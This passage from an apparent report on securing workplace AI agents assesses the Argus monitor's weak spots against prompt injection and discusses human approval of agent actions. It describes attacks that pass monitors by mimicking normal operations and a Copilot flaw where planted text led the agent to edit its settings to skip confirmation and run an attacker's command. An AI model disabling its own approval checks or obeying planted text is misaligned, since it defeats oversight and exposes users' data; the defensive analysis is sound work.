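With Argus, the agents' task completion rate fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points, much less than with CaMeL in the same test. Argus raised many false alarms with GLM-5.2, but these rarely made a task fail, because Argus stopped one command and let the agent try another approach.

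Argus did well against attacks that ran unusual commands, but badly when the planted text was in a web page, a file or search results and the attack used the same operations as normal work. For every model except Opus 4.7, between 53% and 80% of those attacks succeeded. The second model has to judge such cases, so Argus still depends partly on recognising an attack. Argus does not cover attacks that stay within the user's request, such as putting wrong figures into a spreadsheet the user asked the agent to edit.

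Argus also runs only on Linux and follows the programs started by one agent, not several agents working together. A more basic problem for many office assistants is that Argus can only observe the computer it runs on. When an assistant deletes a file through Microsoft's or Google's servers, the company's computer shows only a connection to Microsoft or Google, or nothing if the vendor also runs the assistant. Restrictions at the operating-system level therefore suit coding agents on a company's machines much better than assistants such as Copilot.

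### Asking a person first

A company can also require an employee to approve the assistant's actions before it takes them. This protects against planted instructions and the assistant's own mistakes, and it needs no list of addresses or rules. How well it works depends on how carefully the employee checks each action.

Lan and colleagues argue that asking for approval of every network request defeats the purpose of an agent. They also doubt that users can judge the requests, since a theft may look like a routine connection check. They didn't measure either problem, but a hypothetical example shows how fatigue could set in. If an assistant asks 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, an employee will see a harmful one about every 25 working days. By then she will have approved almost 1,000 harmless ones with no reason to read any of them closely, and many employees would have looked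 for a way to turn the questions off.

Sometimes the agent can turn off confirmation itself. Kashyap and colleagues describe a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which planted text led the agent to change a settings file so that it no longer had to ask for confirmation. It then ran the attacker's command. In PromptArmor's attack on Notion AI, the assistant did ask, but the data had left before the user could answer. An approval step therefore has to run in software that the agent can't change and that blocks the action until the user answers.

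Asking people less often would help. AgentSys separates tools that only read from those that change or send something, and runs its extra check only on the second group. A company could use the same division to decide when to ask a person, and could skip the question for actions that a separate backup makes easy to undo. Lan and colleagues suggest instead that the software track text from outside and ask only when that text has influenced a risky action. Some harmful actions will go ahead without a question if fewer are asked, so the division has to be right.

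What employees see when asked to approve an action also matters. If the screen shows only the agent's description of what it is about to do, an attacker may have supplied that description. Employees can check the action itself if the screen shows the recipient's full address and the exact data being sent.
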